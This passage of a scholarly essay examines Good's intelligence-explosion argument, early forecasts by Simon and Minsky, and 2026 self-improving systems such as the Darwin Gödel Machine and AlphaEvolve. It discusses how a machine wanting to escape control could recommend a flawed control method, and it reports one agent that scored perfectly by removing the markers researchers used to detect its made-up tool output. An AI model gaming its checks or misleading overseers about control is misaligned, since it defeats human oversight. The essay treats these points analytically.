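The fourth step depends on something the first three do not establish, which is that each gain makes the next one no harder to get. Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's ability by 10 per cent, and call the ratio of each gain to the one before it *r*. If every gain is a percentage of the first machine's ability, the total is

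10 + 10*r* + 10*r*² + 10*r*³ + …

This comes to 10/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1, however many redesigns there are, and has no limit when *r* is 1 or more.

| *r* | First three gains (%) | Total after 10 redesigns (%) | Total after 50 redesigns (%) | Limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1 | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 500 | None |
| 1.1 | 10, 11, 12.1 | 159 | 11,639 | None |

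Good gave no such calculation. In every row the first machine designs a better one, as his third step requires, but in the top row the process almost stops after five or six redesigns.

The bottom row describes a series in which each machine is 10 per cent better than the one that designed it. Such a series assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. In his example of how it might fail, a 10 per cent increase leads to one of 5 per cent and then one of 2.5 per cent. Each increase is relative to the previous machine, so the series would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

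Machines could still far surpass human intelligence if *r* were slightly below 1. With a ratio of 0.99, the gains would eventually add up to 1,000 per cent, making the last machines eleven times as able as the first. The ratio could also change, for instance if early machines found many easy improvements and later ones found few.

The ratio also depends on how one measures ability. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage gains become equal steps, so the bottom row would have a ratio of 1 instead of 1.1. Chalmers accepts that some scales would make the argument fail, and restricts it to measures that roughly match ordinary judgments of intelligence. He also offers a version in which a specific ability, such as programming, grows instead of general intelligence. An explosion in programming ability would matter to people only to the extent that it brought other abilities, such as the ability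 to do science.

The ratio measures only the size of the gains, but an explosion must also be fast. Suppose each machine is 10 per cent better than its designer, but the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the last. Ten redesigns would take 1,023 years and multiply ability by only 2.6. Chalmers describes the opposite case, in which each generation also thinks twice as fast. If the first redesign takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. Without physical limits, any number of generations would fit into four years.

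Turing had compared the spread of ideas to an atomic pile. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, introduces the question of returns with the first atomic pile, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation. The total doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had been enough to produce the same factor on their own, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offers the pile as an illustration, not as evidence that intelligence would grow the same way.

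### Diminishing returns and the "bootstrap fallacy"

Yudkowsky sets out one of the reasons to expect the ratio to fall, though he rejects its conclusion. In many computing problems, the number of possibilities multiplies with each step, as it does with each extra digit of a combination lock. Improvement might then grow only with the logarithm of the work. Suppose a million units of work produce six units of improvement. If the machine adds those six units to its work, the new total of 1,000,006 produces about 6.000003 units of improvement. Yudkowsky calls this outcome an "intelligence fizzle".

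He argues against this from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements in the brain don't seem to have become drastically harder to find. Selection also remained the same slow process, whereas a machine could use each improvement in its search for the next.

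Yudkowsky acknowledges that this simplifies the history. Selection for intelligence was probably growing stronger, which could hide diminishing returns. Some of the gain may also have come from a step that a species can take only once, such as acquiring language, which lets it accumulate knowledge. He doubts that every such step is in the past. But the fossil record ends with humans, so it can show at most that returns did not diminish up to the human level, and an ultraintelligent machine would start above that level.

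Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but thinks that a 10 per cent increase in ability would probably lead to an even larger increase. He argues that fairly small differences in people's design ability can greatly affect what they design, as when Turing designs a computer and an average person designs nothing of importance. The example shows how much a better designer can produce, but not that the product will itself be a better designer, since Turing's computers did not go on to design better computers.

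Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that many researchers had come to call the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", because every attempt to build one had stalled. The best-known attempts were AM and Eurisko, programs by the American researcher Douglas Lenat that searched for new concepts and new rules of thumb. Both worked well at first but then stopped making progress. Hall also considers the argument that faster learning requires stronger built-in assumptions, which restrict what a machine can learn.

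Hall accepts that many machines have stopped improving, but doubts that every possible machine must. Chimpanzees learn, yet they will never build a machine as clever as a chimpanzee, so whether a machine can keep improving may depend on how intelligent it is at the start. Evolution faced the same problem as AM, because each new structure enlarged the number of possible next ones. If that problem were unavoidable, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. It didn't, so there must be some way of keeping the search manageable.

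Hall finds an argument from science most compelling. Individual scientists forget, die and get stuck in their assumptions, but the scientific community as a whole has no obvious limit on what it can learn. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates such a community. Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but only once a community of machines at the level of research scientists exists. He therefore expects the takeoff to be slower than others have imagined.

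If Hall is right, Good's third step has a gap, because one machine that surpasses any one person may not be enough to start an explosion. Yudkowsky thinks Good's starting point is "much too strong", because a machine far short of ultraintelligence could start one. The two views are compatible. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would be enough for the argument, but it might take many such machines to outdo a whole profession.

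### Thought, materials and experiments

In the second step of his argument, Good counted designing machines as an intellectual activity, but designers also have to build and test things. He expected people to reach the first ultraintelligent machine by successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment", and he thought some would first have to build small versions. He didn't explain why the machine's successors would need fewer experiments.

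Suppose a redesign takes a year, with eight months of thinking and four months of building and testing. A machine that thinks a thousand times as fast would finish the thinking in about six hours. Building and testing would still take four months, so the whole redesign would be only about three times as fast.

Yudkowsky agrees that some sciences depend on their instruments. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly be more frustrated by the wait for telescope time. But he points out that most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking is usually the limit. He argues that if instruments became the bottleneck, a rational investor would spend more on faster ones, though he concedes that progress might still not be fast. The closed laboratories are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show what limits research when people do the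 thinking, and faster thinkers could be limited by their instruments instead.

How much a machine must experiment also depends on what it is changing. Making a new chip requires a factory, while writing new software requires only a computer. Yudkowsky therefore expects a machine to improve its software first, and to spread onto existing hardware before waiting for new chips. Energy and money could also run short. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature stop for lack of resources, but he thinks the foreseeable supply of energy would last for many generations of machines.

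### The first machine is a child machine

Good's argument starts from an ultraintelligent machine, and he also described how people might create one. He expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment, and wrote that "the instruction of the machine will resemble that of a child". In the same introduction he wrote, "Later machines will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines", and declined to guess what principles they would use. In his account, a machine reaches ultraintelligence by learning and only then begins to design its successors, but his paragraph on the intelligence explosion covers only the second stage.

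The first stage closely resembles Turing's plan, although Good's reference list does not include him. Good proposed a learning rule for the connections between artificial neurons. Each connection has one of a fixed set of strengths. Whenever a connection helps to activate or inhibit a neuron, its strength has a small chance of moving up one step, and when it has gone unused for long enough, its strength has a small chance of moving down one. If the chance of moving up were 1 in 100, a single lucky success would almost certainly change nothing, but 300 successes would raise the strength by about three steps. Good wanted the chances to be small because much of the network would be active at any moment, and the strengths would otherwise change too quickly for the machine to be useful.

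This is learning from experience. Good thought that teaching would be easier if the machine were partly a robot, because a robot's activity is concrete.

He also expected the machine to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many things at once. By his estimates of the speed of electronics and the number of neurons in the cortex, unchanged since 1959, a machine that did one thing at a time could do the work of only about a million neurons, or one five-thousandth of the cortex. Good admitted that this comparison might overstate what a machine would need, because neurons are unreliable and the brain probably does some of its work more than once. He suggested replacing the wires between artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters and receivers, which would be more strongly connected the more accurately they were tuned. A large ordinary computer would assist the network.

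Like Turing, Good wanted a faster way to teach than reward and punishment. The machine would have to handle ordinary language fluently, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and later learn quickly from it. It would also have to store the meanings of statements instead of their wording. If each idea could be worded in a hundred ways, a machine that stored wordings would need 10,000 links to connect two ideas, while a machine that stored meanings would need only one link.

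Good thought that a network could learn meanings through reinforcement, so its designers would not have to solve every problem of semantics first. He based this on his theory of the brain, which built on the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that neurons form groups, called cell assemblies, that become active together. Good added smaller groups, called subassemblies, that several assemblies can share. He proposed that a statement leaves some subassemblies active in the listener, making related thoughts more likely to come next. Good called the theory speculative and said that more quantitative theory and experiments might disprove it.

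Good had connected teaching and designing more directly in a 1962 essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times as much, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than the baby-level machine. People could then educate the machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

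During the machine's education, a teacher judges whether it has improved. Good did not specify who or what would judge at the later stage, when a machine would have to recognise a better design than its own. Education could also slow the explosion. If every new machine needed ten years of education, ten generations would take a century, unless each machine could copy what it had learnt into the next.

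### Twice the cost of a human mind

In August 1962 B. V. Bowden, a British writer on computers, said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. He thought Bowden's remark showed that highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion.

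The 1962 comparison with Newton gives this some support, since an exceptional human brain doesn't need twice the material of an ordinary one. But an ultraintelligent machine must *far* surpass Newton, and we have no such brain from which to learn what that takes. Hall points out that people might be able to build their intellectual equal, which could then build its own equal, without either being able to build anything better. Spending twice as much might also only make the machine faster. Hall calculated that, if computers kept improving at their usual rate, a human-level program would, ten years after it first appeared, run a thousand times as fast as a person and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He treated whether it could learn anything a person could not as a separate question.

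To value an ultraintelligent machine, Good started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, one "megakeynes" (£10¹⁷), because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Simulating all of a person's neurons at ten dollars each might cost $100 billion, but he doubted that anybody would provide more than a "millikeynes" (£100 million).

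On these figures, spending a millikeynes would break even if it had one chance in a billion of producing the machine. The result depends almost entirely on the machine's value, which Good had guessed. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do harm instead. If a disaster would do as much harm as success would do good, a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster would cancel the expected benefit.

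Good expected that until somebody built the machine, people and computers working very closely together would perform the best intellectual feats. The computer would bring speed and accuracy, and the person would bring imagination. His example was a chess player who uses a computer as rough paper, and he noted that much of what takes imagination in an amateur is routine for a master. He thought that by about 1980 the results of such partnerships would probably persuade donors to give large grants for further work. This partly addresses the funding problem, because people would not have to pay for the whole project on the strength of an argument.

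### "Docile enough"

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and Yudkowsky both quote the passage but stop just before this condition, though both discuss the dangers elsewhere. Without the condition, Good seems to promise that people can leave all further inventing to machines.

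Good's condition, that the first machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, leaves the problem of control for the machine to solve. People would not need to know in advance how to control something cleverer than themselves, but they would be relying on the machine's advice before they had any other means of control. A machine that wanted to escape control could recommend a method that did not work, and people might not be clever enough to find the flaw. Good also required only the first machine to be docile, but the explosion consists of its successors.

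He thought the outcome could be bad. He opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he also considered that the human race might become redundant. He wondered whether a machine could feel pain, and whether people should dismantle one when it became obsolete. In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers of the ultraintelligent machine.

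### What Good predicted, and when

In the conclusions of his 1965 paper, Good judged it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century" and that it would be the last invention they would need to make, because it would lead to an intelligence explosion. He made several other predictions in the paper, including some with dates, some that depend on a condition, and some technical claims about how the first machine would work.

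| Kind | What Good predicted | Date or condition | How sure he was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated | People build an ultraintelligent machine | By the end of 2000 | "More probable than not" |
| Dated | Feats by people working closely with machines attract large grants | About 1980 | "Likely" |
| Dated | Large computers reach a billion pulses a second | About 1980 | "Surely" |
| Conditional | An intelligence explosion occurs | If people build an ultraintelligent machine | "Unquestionably" |
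| Conditional | People need make no further inventions | If that machine is also docile | No doubt expressed |
| Conditional | Ultraintelligence costs twice as much as human-level intelligence | If people can build a human-level machine | "Fairly probable" |
| Technical | The first ultraintelligent machine uses a very large artificial neural network | None | "Likely" |
| Technical | Reinforcement provides part of its education | None | No doubt expressed |
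| Technical | It has great facility with language | None | No doubt expressed |

Good was most confident about the intelligence explosion, the claim for which he had the least evidence. In his main dated claim, he called it "more probable than not" that the machine would arrive by 2000. That could mean anything from just over 50 per cent to near certainty, so it is much weaker than saying the machine would arrive by then. His technical claims don't depend on the date, so a very large neural network that people taught partly by reinforcement could support his view of how to build the machine even if it appeared decades late.

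Good was more specific in the 1962 essay, where he put the explosion in 1978. According to Muehlhauser, he gave the cost as 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. The central figure is five times the $100 million he had mentioned in his 1959 lecture. Good finished the first draft of the 1965 paper in April 1963, so within about a year he had replaced a single date with a claim about the rest of the century. The two predictions are compatible, because someone who expects a machine in about 1978 should also think it will probably arrive by 2000.

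In the 1970 paper, Good again expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which had yet to arrive. Muehlhauser quotes his date as "c. 1994 ± 10", or 1984 to 2004, which runs a few years past the twentieth century. In 1962 Good had expected the explosion in 16 years, but in 1970 he expected the machine that would start it to take another 24.

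## What Simon, Newell and Minsky predicted, 1957 to 1970

While Good reasoned about machines that nobody had built, Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky were writing AI programs. They also made some of the most quoted forecasts of the period. They predicted a chess champion within ten years, machines able to do any job within twenty, and a rapid evolution of programs that improve themselves. Each forecast resembles Good's intelligence explosion, but whether it describes the same thing depends on what its author expected to improve the machines, since people could supply most of the improvement by writing better programs.

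### Four predictions at a banquet

On 14 November 1957, Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The society's members used mathematics and computers to help run large organisations. Simon and Newell (1958) published the address as joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

Simon told his audience that their methods suited well-structured problems, which have a goal that can be stated in numbers and a known procedure for reaching it. Most of an executive's decisions are not well structured. A sick-leave policy consists of words, nobody has an exact measure of a good school system, and most practical problems have no workable procedure, so people use heuristics. Simon said that computers could now use heuristics too, and added that "we know also how to program computers to learn to do these things" (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when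 machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

He admitted that he had very few examples. A program by Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. The Logic Theorist searched for proofs, another program played fair checkers, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music using the counterpoint of Palestrina. On this basis Simon predicted that within ten years, so by November 1967:

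1. a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
2. a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

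None of the four predictions requires a machine to improve itself. A chess champion that got every rule from a programmer would fulfil the first as well as one that had taught itself, and the last is about psychologists.

Simon then said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected their ability to do these things to increase rapidly until, "in a visible future", they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This undated forecast comes closer to self-improvement than his dated predictions, because learning is one of the abilities that would grow, and a machine that keeps getting better at learning might be learning to learn. But Simon based his dated predictions partly on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", so he was counting on researchers to write better programs. The machines he described learned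 from experience, using programs that people had written.

One of Simon's examples was a machine that designed machines, a manufacturer's computer that designed small electric motors from the customer's specifications. The motors couldn't design anything themselves, and Simon didn't suggest giving the computer the specifications for a better computer. His broader forecast still implied that machines would be able to design computers, because people already did so and he expected machines to match the range of the human mind. Good's argument starts from a stronger version of this premise. Simon and Newell stopped at machines that matched people and did not ask what those machines would design.

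The mathematician Richard Bellman thought the predictions were, in Simon and Newell's summary (*Reply*, 1958), "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". His letter, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, jokingly offered would-be prophets a Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." The joke works against the undated forecast that machines would match the human mind, because one might always do so later, whereas a single machine could refute a prediction that none ever would. It is less fair to the four predictions with a deadline, which anyone could check in 1967.

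### Any work that a man can do

Simon went further in a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) reports that he would be surprised if nobody duplicated the brain's problem-solving abilities "within the next decade". He expected machines to be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than twenty-five years". He thought the eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace than the brain.

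In the essay's best-known sentence, Simon predicts that "within twenty years", or by 1980, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do". He reprinted the essay in a 1965 book, and dating the prediction from the book moves the deadline to 1985.

Simon nevertheless expected people to go on working, because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that workers should do what they are *relatively* best at. In one of his examples, a computer is a thousand times as fast as a bookkeeper at arithmetic, but only a hundred times as fast as a stenographer at taking dictation. An hour of computer time can save a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred hours of dictation. A firm will therefore use the computer for bookkeeping, and stenographers will make up a larger share of its staff, even though the computer is faster at both jobs.

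Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, read Simon's famous sentence in context and found it unclear whether he meant machines with human-level intelligence, because he expected people to keep so many jobs. The stenographer example suggests that he did. Comparative advantage leaves work for people even when machines are better at everything, so a list of jobs that people keep doesn't imply that machines can't do them.

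As Langlois summarises the list, people would be left with maintenance, management, personal services, some manual work, and the design of products, processes and organisations, which would include designing the machines. By 1980 Simon's machines would have been able to design their successors, but firms would have had more profitable work for them. Comparative advantage could delay the use of computers as designers but not rule it out, because the reasoning holds only while computer time is scarce. Once a firm has enough computers for all its bookkeeping, it might as well set the spare ones to designing computers, even if they are only slightly faster than engineers.

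Simon does not seem to have expected an explosion. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books* answering the economist Robert Heilbroner, Simon (1966) asked whether either of them would have trouble spending $14,000 a year, the average he foresaw for 1986, or $28,000, the average for 2006. The world's economic problems, he wrote, were "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance". Doubling in twenty years means growing by about 3.5 per cent a year, and he expected that rate to continue for two decades after machines became able to do any work. He may have chosen round figures to make his point, but he would probably have chosen higher ones if he had expected machines to redesign themselves faster and faster.

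### When computers program themselves

In the 1960s Simon also wrote that programming as an occupation was far more likely to "become extinct" than to "become all-powerful". He added, "More and more, computers will program themselves." The AI researcher Andrew Ng quoted this in 2025 to dispute it. Programming became easier in the 1960s, when keyboards replaced punched cards, and Ng argues that this made that a better time to learn it.

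Automatic programming is a step toward machines that design their successors, because a better machine needs better programs and something has to write them. By itself, though, it does not produce a self-improvement loop. A routine that writes a payroll program in an hour instead of ten weeks saves a firm a lot of work, but like the post office's design routine, it gets no better at writing programs unless it also writes its own improved replacement.

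The phrase could also mean something much more modest, such as a compiler. By 1960 programmers already had compilers to turn their formulas into machine instructions, but a person still decided what each program should do.

### Minsky's "genuine capacity for self-improvement"

Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, wrote about self-improvement far more precisely in September 1966, in an article that Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* quotes. He argued that to improve itself substantially, a program needs at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. If it also has a model of its own workings, it can treat improving itself as another problem to solve. The machine he had planned in 1955 had a model only of its environment. Good had left open how a machine would recognise a design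 better than its own. Minsky made the ability to recognise improvements a requirement, but did not explain how a program could acquire it.

He thought the programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough" because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Von Neumann had described a similar limit for machines that build other machines. In an invented example, a program of 10,000 instructions can improve programs of up to 1,000 instructions, so it can't improve itself. If researchers raise its limit to 10,000, it can, but the improved version may have 11,000 instructions. The process then stops after one round unless the new version can also handle longer programs than the old one could.

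Once people had devised programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", Minsky wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin", and the presence of "intellectually superior beings" would utterly change people's activities and hopes. He doubted whether people could keep control of the machines. This is a forecast of machines that design their successors, because the program designs a better version of itself, and the word "process" implies that the better version does the same. Like Good's intelligence explosion, the forecast is conditional. Minsky did not say when people would write such a program, or why the process would be rapid.

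Minsky gave no date for the evolutionary process, but he did give rough dates for other things. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying in 1961, at the age of 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He did not say in either forecast that machines would do the improving. At a panel discussion in 1961, he said he would bet that an existing computer, the IBM 704, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

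### Three to eight years, according to *Life*

Minsky's most famous prediction comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reported him as saying that "in from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978, there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would then "begin to educate itself with fantastic speed", reach the level of a genius in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. Other researchers told Darrach that the timetable was too optimistic, and many of them suggested 15 years instead.

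In this quotation the machine becomes a genius by educating itself, which is learning, and nothing suggests that it redesigns itself. A machine that learns how to learn might speed up in this way, but the quotation includes no explanation of the speed.

Later in the article Darrach described a different mechanism. Researchers at Project MAC, the MIT group to which Minsky belonged, reasoned that a computer able to program a computer would soon lead to one that could design and build a computer far more intelligent than itself, "and so on indefinitely". This is Good's loop, with Simon's self-programming computer as its first stage. Darrach reported Minsky as saying, "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control."

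Darrach also wrote about the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who was tired of writing a new computer program for each problem in chemistry. Lederberg wanted to teach the computer how people wrote these programs so that it could write its own, and he expected to see programs that write programs that write programs. But if each program was only as good as the one that wrote it, such a chain could grow to any length without any improvement.

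Minsky disputed the article. Muehlhauser cites two histories of AI: one mentions a long rebuttal in which Minsky denied quotations, and the other reports that he vehemently denied the forecast of three to eight years. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up". Bert Raphael, a leader of the robot project, said his team had never demonstrated the robot to Darrach, although Darrach describes hurrying after it down a corridor. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

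Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal, so it is unclear whether Minsky also denied the remark about the spiral. A denial would matter little, because he had published much the same idea in 1966. But only Darrach reported him promising a machine within eight years. In print, Minsky had allowed a generation or a lifetime. He later recalled that he had agreed with John McCarthy's estimate of four to 400 years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing it is from 1981, so the recollection is weak evidence of what he believed in 1970.

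### Who expected a loop

| Forecast | What makes the machines better | Kind of self-improvement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Better programs for learning and solving problems, which people write | Learning from experience | November 1967 for the four predictions; none for matching the range of the human mind |
| Simon, 1960s | Better programs, more and more of them written by computers | A step towards designing a successor, without a loop | 1980 for the ability to do any work |
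| Minsky, 1966 | A program works on its own improvement, using a model of itself | Designing a successor, again and again | None |
| Remark that Minsky disowned, 1970 | A machine educates itself | Learning, by an unexplained method | 1973 to 1978 for average human intelligence |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine designs a better machine | Designing a successor, again and again | 2000 for the first machine; none for the explosion |

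Simon and Newell published no forecasts in which machines keep designing better machines, but Good and Minsky both did. They disagreed about how capable the first such machine would have to be. Good's far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, whereas Minsky's only has to understand and improve a program as complicated as itself, which it might do while still being worse than people at most things.

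Few other forecasts from the 1960s describe such a loop. The timeline by lukeprog includes *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones in which a superpower's computer improves itself enough to take control. Cade, also writing in 1966, expected governments to build machines with superhuman intelligence through a major national effort, a forecast that leaves the designing to people. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, whom Muehlhauser quotes, predicted in 1960 that people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work.

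These predictions are too few to show how common the idea was. In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27 per cent said within 20 years and 42 per cent said more than 50, but their answers don't cover how computers would get there. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast of how quickly the field would reach human-level intelligence, so researchers who expected machines to design their successors may never have said so in print.

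## What machines do of each kind in 2026

In 2026, nearly every AI system learns from experience, and a few research systems rewrite their own code or part of how they learn. None designs its successor alone, although at Anthropic, AI now writes most of the code used to build the next model.

### Training on text, then on answers a program can check

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets most of its ability from two stages of training. In the first, it predicts text. The training software gives the network a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Suppose the passage is "Boil the eggs for ten" and the network gives "minutes" a probability of 0.60. The next word is "minutes", so the learning rule changes the weights very slightly to raise that probability. The software does this for trillions of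 words, and the network picks up some physics, for example, because it can't predict physics textbooks well without it.

In the second stage the model learns by reinforcement, on tasks such as solving mathematics problems with known answers or writing programs that must pass tests. It might write sixteen solutions to one problem and get four right. The learning rule then makes the choices in those four more likely and the choices in the other twelve less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clean example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it by reinforcement, with no worked solutions to copy. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

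The two stages depend on each other because rewards and punishments carry very little information, as Turing pointed out in 1950. A 2,000-word solution earns only one bit, right or wrong. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct solution, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. After training on a large part of what people have written, it gets some problems right and can then learn from those solutions by reinforcement. Both stages are learning from experience in the strict sense, since the weights change under a rule that engineers chose beforehand.

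In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that the first stage is nearing its limit, because models have used up most of the best human writing and imitating people is a poor way to discover what no person knows. They wanted machines to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. Their main example was AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated about 100 million more using a proof checker.

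AlphaProof's results could be checked reliably with little computation, which is true of few human activities. Silver and Sutton proposed using measurements from the world instead, such as heart rate and hours of sleep for a program that gives health advice. But a low heart rate can be a sign of illness as well as fitness, so somebody would still have to decide which measurements count and how much.

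Another difference from Turing's child machine is that most present models' weights stop changing once a company releases them. The child machine would have kept changing for as long as the schoolmaster taught it. A user who corrects a model's mistake may get a better answer later in the same conversation, because the correction is part of the model's input, but the next user gets the same weights as before. The company may train a later model on records of such conversations, but that is closer to starting another child machine than to teaching the old one.

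Developers can still improve a released model's behaviour by changing the text it receives. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) describes two systems that do this. GEPA uses records of a model's past runs to rewrite its instructions, and ACE keeps adding to a playbook. The post office could similarly leave its sorter's weights unchanged and give the sorter a growing list of awkward addresses.

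In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested the results of this kind of training by running the imitation game. Each interrogator had five minutes with a person and a program side by side. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73 per cent of its games, so they were right in only 27 per cent. Turing had predicted that they would be right at most 70 per cent of the time. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56 per cent of its games, GPT-4o in 21 per cent, and ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s, in 23 per cent.

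GPT-4.5 and Llama got these results when instructed to play a particular character. Without the character, both fell below 40 per cent, so whoever wrote it deserves some of the credit. The models' weights did not change during the games.

### A coding agent that edits its own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that determines what input the model receives and which tools it can use. The program is short enough for the model to rewrite. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a system in which the model rewrites this program in a loop.

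1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. A language model examines records of tasks on which that agent failed, and proposes a change.
3. The agent makes the change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive with its score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The useful changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a routine for producing several solutions and choosing among them.

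Editing code is both the task the system scores its agents on and the way they change themselves. A better agent should therefore also be better at improving agents, which would make this learning to learn. Zhang and colleagues checked this by running a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and the resulting agents scored lower. This is good evidence that having improved agents make the changes helped, though it comes from only two tests and a limited number of runs.

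Much of the machine stays fixed. The language model never changes, so rewriting can't help with a bug that the model couldn't fix with any tools. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also point out that parts of the search process stay the same, since people wrote the rule for picking agents and chose the tests. In a separate trial, Zhang and colleagues gave the system the task of stopping agents from making up the output of tools they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up output.

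Other systems change more of the learning process. The clearest case is the reinforcement rule that Google DeepMind's agents discovered, because the learning rule itself changed. AIDE², from the company Weco, improves the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter, and an outer loop keeps the changes that score better on separate tests. Lu wants researchers to compare the old and new improvers on the same starting agents with the same budget, and to identify any outer search or evaluation that stays fixed. Without such a comparison, a new improver can look better only because it started with a better agent.

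### Better parts for the next model

In 2026 people mostly use "recursive self-improvement" to mean a chain of machines that each design the next, as Conitzer (2026) does in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* defines it more loosely, as future models directing their own training and using what they learn in one round to guide the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for systems that do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing successive improvements with limited human direction. As Salvaggio notes, people also tie the phrase to AI's growing capacity to write code without supervision, which is a much smaller achievement.

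By the strictest of these definitions nobody has recursive self-improvement, but machines do design parts of their successors. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, reported three results that bear on Google's own AI:

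- a rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide;
- a simpler arithmetic circuit for a coming generation of Google's AI chips;
- a 23 per cent speed-up of a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent.

The third result completes a loop, since one Gemini model shortened the training of another, but the loop is weak. A run of 100 days would finish in 99, and if every generation saved another 1 per cent, ten generations would save less than 10 per cent. The figures imply that the calculation took up about a twentieth of the training time, so eliminating it would have saved only about 5 per cent. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said the feedback loop took months.

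### What 80 per cent of the code amounts to

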